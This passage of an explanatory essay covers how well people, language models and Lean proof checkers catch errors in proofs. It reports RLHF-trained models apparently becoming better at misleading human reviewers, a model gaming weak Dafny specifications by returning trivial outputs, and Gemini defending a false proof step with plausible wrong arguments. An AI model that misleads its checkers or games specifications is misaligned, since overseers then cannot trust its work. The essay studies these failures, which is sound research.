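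To find a false step, experts also have to read the proof. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, recalls that ten reviewers and advisers at four journals evaluated a 2019 paper he co-wrote that contained a flawed proof. He believes that none of them read the proof. An incorrect result in a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, who later won a Nobel prize, stood for more than 40 years even though the paper had been cited over 2,000 times. These are one author's recollections and a few papers he picked because he knew they were wrong, so they can't show how often referees miss errors. They do suggest that a paper's long acceptance is weak evidence that anyone has checked each step.

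Reviewers who do read may have too little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. Before the model had any training on human approval, the reviewers were wrong 41–43% of the time, not much better than guessing.

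Wen and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward designed to match people's judgements. The model didn't get noticeably better at the questions, but it became more convincing. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. In a separate programming task, where reviewers had ten minutes and could run the code, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

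The increases that Wen and colleagues reported are no longer a sound basis for predicting what ordinary training on human approval does, though for a while they looked like strong evidence that it teaches models to mislead reviewers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They re-ran only that setting, so the question remains open.

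The "sneaky" prover described earlier is better evidence that training can make errors harder for people to notice. The reviewers' poor results before RLHF are also informative, because the criticism is about the training.

### When the checker knows the answer

Many checkers have an answer key, as the people who labelled PRM800K and ProcessBench did. Yeadon and colleagues tested how a key affects model checkers. They gave the eight models the right answer and a warning that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step.

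Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796, and the models named the exact false step in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1%. The gain in detection came from solutions with wrong final answers, where the share flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points and every model flagged at least 85%. For solutions with a right final answer but a false step, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval for the change: −19.6 to +3.0), so there is no evidence of a gain and no firm evidence of a loss.

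A program that only compared final answers with the answer key would get a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on these solutions, higher than the average model given the key. It would flag all 83 solutions with a wrong answer, miss all 24 that had a right answer but contained an error, and raise no false alarms. Among solutions with a right answer, where this comparison can't detect errors, the models averaged 0.586 without the key and 0.597 with it, both close to guessing.

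The researchers then gave seven of the models false answer keys for 82 solutions, each listing the solution's wrong answer as the correct one. The models flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 38.9 points less often than with no key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without a key but only 19% with the false one.

The false key led models to fail to report specific errors they were able to find, beyond removing a general suspicion about the answer. In 177 cases, a model without a key had identified the exact first false step. The same model, starting afresh each time, passed the solution in 98 of those cases with the false key and in only two with the true key.

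False keys also led the models to report errors where there were none. The models checked 50 sound solutions, each paired with a false key taken from another model's wrong answer to the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the model flagged a step in the middle of the derivation rather than the mismatch between the conclusion and the key.

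Relying on an answer key is reasonable if the key is reliable, because a right answer makes a sound derivation more likely. But Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and judged the reference answer incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. If a model reproduced one of those answers, a grader relying on the key would count the match in the derivation's favor, even though nobody had falsified the key on purpose.

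The study didn't test whether people respond to answer keys as these models did. If they do, the human labels behind some process reward models (PRMs) and benchmarks may miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer. The study's own labels may have the same problem, since the labellers had the reference answers. The lead author also had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error.

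Most of those 24 errors were minor. Eight were in a branch that the model abandoned or in a claim that it later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes that didn't affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two cases. One was a question about how a mute on the bridge changes a violin's behaviour, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" and gave the fall in amplitude as the reason. The frequency does go down, but this is because the mute adds mass.

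Missing any of these errors would not have harmed a reader who needed only the answer. None of the errors came from a model trained to satisfy a checker, so the miss rates are only weak evidence of how often errors that such training might produce would be missed.

### Confirming a flaw and finding one

A checker can also get help from someone who suspects a particular step. In May 2026, Toda asked several AI systems to check Tirole's flawed 1985 proof about asset bubbles. In each of three cases, the proof argues that the interest rate must settle at a particular value because one quantity shrinks to zero. That doesn't follow in the second case, where the interest rate could instead grow without limit.

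Toda tried Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Refine, a paid paper-review service. None of them found this flaw when he simply asked for a check. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro noticed a gap elsewhere in the proof but still called the result and its core logic correct.

Toda then asked ChatGPT Pro why the first quantity going to zero should determine the interest rate. ChatGPT Pro identified the faulty case from that question alone and explained why the inference was unjustified. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Gemini defended the step with a series of plausible but wrong arguments, and stopped defending it only after Toda uploaded the published correction.

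Toda concludes that these systems make it easier to check a suspected flaw but do not locate the flaw themselves. The Tirole proof fits that conclusion, but his other tests support it less clearly. He gave ChatGPT Pro a 1992 proof by Narayana Kocherlakota, which assumes that a sequence that does not converge must keep jumping by at least some fixed amount. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample, because it does not converge even though the gaps between its successive values shrink toward zero. ChatGPT Pro found the error from a neutral first prompt and supplied a similar counterexample and a corrected proof. It also found the main gaps in Toda's own 2019 paper on the first attempt, while Gemini and Claude called that proof correct.

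The corrections to both papers had been public for years, so ChatGPT Pro may have seen them during training. Prior exposure is less likely in the Tirole test, because the correction came out in a journal only that month and Toda had turned off web search and memory. But a working paper with the correction had been online since July 2025, so the model could have seen that correction too. Toda thinks it unlikely that the model had retrieved its counterexample, which differed from the published one.

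He challenged only steps he knew were wrong. A system that agrees whenever a user objects would do well on this test, but it might abandon a sound step just as readily. A counterexample is better evidence than an admission because anyone can check it without trusting the system that produced it.

The question that worked on ChatGPT Pro was narrow and concerned why one statement follows from another. A step-level checker could apply the same question to every line without first knowing which might be wrong. The one-step test in the physics study was similar, and it found slightly fewer errors than reading the whole solution did. But the models in that test only had to give a verdict and a one-sentence reason for each step, not a proof or a counterexample.

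## Formal proof checkers and the gaps they leave

A proof assistant is software that accepts a step only if it comes with a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language that gives every expression exactly one meaning. Commands called tactics can find and fill in routine steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in the resulting proof against fixed rules.

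In Lean, the fraction problem from the start becomes:

```
theorem numerator (x : ℚ) (h : x / (3 * x - 7) = 2 / 5) : x = 14
```

Here x is a rational number, h names the given equation, and the claim to prove comes after the last colon. The four-line derivation went straight from the fraction to 5x = 2(3x − 7). In Lean, the author must first prove that 3x − 7 is not zero, because cross-multiplying is valid only then. This proof takes a line or two. Lean defines any number divided by zero as 0, so if 3x − 7 were zero, the fraction would equal 0 instead of 2/5. A tactic for linear arithmetic then derives x = 14 from 5x = 6x − 14.

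The premise that the written solution left out happens to be true. But in the square-root derivation, the missing premise was that x + 2 = x² implies √(x + 2) = x, which is false for x = −1. Nobody can prove it, so the derivation would stop there.

An accepted proof meets four of the five conditions under which passing every step guarantees a sound derivation. Every inference is written out, and the kernel checks them all, has every definition and theorem they rely on, and passes only steps that follow. A longer proof is therefore no more likely to contain an invalid step. Obfuscation can't get a false claim through either. To prove in Lean that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible factors into 100 ranges, an author would need to prove that each range contains no factor. One of those 100 claims is false and so has no proof, even though nobody knows which one it is.

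The derivation must also state the right problem in its opening lines and answer that problem in its last line. The proof checker's kernel can't test this, because it has only the formal statement of the problem.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The altered version of the fraction derivation dropped a factor and gave a numerator of 7, which makes the fraction 7/14. Suppose someone uses Lean to check that answer:

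```
theorem check : 7 / (3 * 7 - 7) = 2 / 5 := rfl
```

Lean accepts this. The command `rfl` makes it compute both sides and compare them. The line doesn't specify the type of number, so Lean uses natural numbers, for which division drops the remainder. Both 7/14 and 2/5 are therefore 0. The theorem is true and its proof is correct, but 7 is the wrong answer to the word problem. If the author writes `(7 : ℚ)` for the first 7, Lean uses fractions, and the proof fails because 7/14 does not equal 2/5.

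Rechecking the proof would never reveal this mistake. Someone who knows Lean's conventions has to compare the theorem with the original question, which can be slow for research mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a project to formalise a recent result in advanced mathematics, in which a team of experts spent a month translating only the statement of the key intermediate theorem.

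An author can also leave parts of a proof unproved. Lean compiles a file that uses the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, though it gives a warning. The keyword `axiom` adds a premise without proof, and if the axioms contradict one another, every statement can be proved. `native_decide` relies on compiled code, so a reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`, but the reader has to request the list and know which entries are standard.

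The kernel could also have a bug, but it is small enough for people to study closely, and independent checkers can rerun the same proofs. None of the failures below came from a kernel bug.

Many claims have no complete formal version. In the question about the violin mute, Lean could check that a frequency falls as mass increases, given a formula that relates them, but not that the formula describes a real violin. Verified software has a similar gap. According to Tan, Amazon has verified Cedar, a language for access rules, using a specification in Lean, and has tested the production program against that specification. The link between the proof and the production program therefore depends partly on tests.

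### What a model learns from an exact reward

Tan's own experiments show what can happen when a developer trains a model against an exact checker. The experiments use Dafny, a programming language in which an automatic prover checks that a function's code always meets its formal specification. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 618 programming tasks, each with a specification and an empty function to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or switched off verification also earned 0.

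On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Given the partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have passed verification. The system had logged the model's programs for five held-out tasks throughout training, and Tan then looked at these.

In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0 whatever the input. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a function that computed the answer as ab − a − b + 1. The model's program just called that function. Both programs meet their specifications, so the verifier correctly passed them.

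Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed reasonably faithful, revealed little of the solution and weren't trivial. On these, training raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. The tasks were also harder and required a different answer format, so weak specifications don't explain the whole difference from the first run. Letting the model read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times raised the share of tasks solved from 9.7% to 31.1%.

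A model trained against a process reward model (PRM) can exploit both the PRM's errors and flaws in the problem statement. With an exact checker, it can exploit only the statement. This is an improvement because a person can read and correct the statement, but much of the benefit disappears if the model writes the statement too. For example, a model that translates word problems into Lean and is rewarded whenever its proof compiles could earn that reward by proving theorems like the one about 7/14.

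### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

Most proofs are in prose, and translating them into Lean takes expert work. *LeanPRM* uses Lean only to label training data for a verifier that reads prose. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof as numbered sentences and pairs each one with a Lean step. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because it might then repair the mistakes the researchers want to collect. Lean checks the steps in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. In step 5 of a six-step group theory proof, the model asserted without justification that a certain operation leaves an element unchanged, so steps 5 and 6 were labeled incorrect.

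A Lean step can also fail because of a syntax error even when the mathematics is correct. A second model call reads the error message, tries once to repair the syntax, and classifies any remaining failure. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps, with no human labels.

The "correct" labels are more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. In a blind audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the Lean code, but in each of the two most common kinds they kept, the auditor judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A verifier trained on these labels will probably learn to flag some sound steps.

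The table compares two 4-billion-parameter verifiers trained the same way on different labels. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench contain proofs of competition problems. LeanPRM-Bench has 200 held-out proofs produced the same way as the Lean-labelled training data. The rows use different measures, but each runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels | Best of four commercial models |
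|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |

The Lean labels gave better results on every benchmark except ProcessBench. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas Lean rejects any step without a proof. The short solutions in ProcessBench also resemble those in PRM800K. The researchers didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so the gains may come partly from training on proofs rather than from the Lean labels.

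Choosing a correct proof remained difficult. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the Lean-trained verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The verifier trained on PRM800K did so 33.2% of the time. It accepted about 79% of all the proofs, though only about 30% were correct.

The exact check covers only the Lean steps used to make the labels. A language model judged whether the prose matched those steps. The finished verifier does not take Lean as input, so its output on a new proof is a prediction, like that of any other process reward model (PRM).

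### Formal structure in ordinary language

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep the layout of a formal proof but use mathematical prose instead of a formal language. A language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and records which modules rely on which others. These dependencies can't form a loop, so no module can depend on its own conclusion through a chain of others.

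The same model then checks each module separately, taking as given the conclusions of any other modules that module relies on. It must also check that the premises of those conclusions hold where the module uses them. A further call decides which objections matter, since some concern only typos. The whole process runs several times, and one run that finds an error is enough to reject the proof.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. In the rewritten proof, the exact earlier result appeared next to the lemma that misused it, and the checker flagged the lemma.

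The team compared this modular method with asking the same model to find errors in the original proof. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both approaches found around 90% of the false steps, but the modular one flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. In a second test, on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the modular method also did better, but both approaches missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

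A smaller test used 16 solutions from the second round of First Proof, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the modular method found 66% of the errors and the direct approach found 54%. About three-quarters of the objections from each method were correct. The modular method found about three more errors than the direct approach, which is weak evidence on its own.

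Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the guarantee of correctness to cover mathematics that formal libraries can't yet express. It still makes premises explicit and checks each part separately, but the checker is a language model and can miss errors. A model translating a flawed proof might also repair it without comment, so the method includes an optional comparison with the original.

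### Lean proofs beside unchecked prose

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check the model's formal proofs but not all of its written reasoning. Its questions give some premises in English and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. One asks whether a man called Elian has bad taste. The premises imply that he is experienced, and that if he is experienced, he can't both lack refinement and be sophisticated. He is sophisticated, he either lacks refinement or has good taste, and he can't have both good and bad taste.

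The system translates the premises into Lean axioms, and the model tries to prove the statement or its negation. For the statement "Elian has bad taste", the negation has a short proof: Elian doesn't lack refinement, so he has good taste, and therefore doesn't have bad taste. This conclusion is certain given the axioms. But if a faulty translation added the axiom that Elian lacks refinement, the axioms would contradict one another, and Lean would accept proofs of both the statement and its negation.

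The model also writes reasoning in English for each possible answer. Training rewards it for correct verdicts, for proofs that Lean accepts, and for agreement between its verdicts, proofs and final answer. Chen and colleagues state that these checks do not independently verify every step of the English reasoning, so a false sentence can accompany a valid proof. An answer of "unknown" has no proof, and failing to prove either a statement or its negation doesn't show that neither can be proved.

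Lean's error messages helped the model repair its work. Over successive rounds, the share of translations that passed Lean's checks rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, and the share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. However, a translation can pass these checks and still misstate the premises.

The system averaged 96.5% correct answers on six benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When it finds no valid proof, it uses the model's own prediction, so the 96.5% includes answers that Lean never confirmed. The team had also removed questions that it couldn't formalise, and true-or-false questions without an accepted proof, so the result may not carry over to questions that are harder to formalise.

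### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by one of its models, each with a proof in Lean, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 families of results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. About 42% of the main results have one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre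 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half the results came out without full verification.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Those two papers could have failed even if every line of their own reasoning was correct, because they took the construction as given. According to Fakti, OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts and said an internal audit had found the problems. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

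Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts don't give an error rate, because there may be errors in manuscripts that no one has checked closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that his concern is with the results that have no Lean proof. Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

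Even a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it.

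A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case, the theorem could be proved even if the paper contained a false step, because Lean checked a different derivation.
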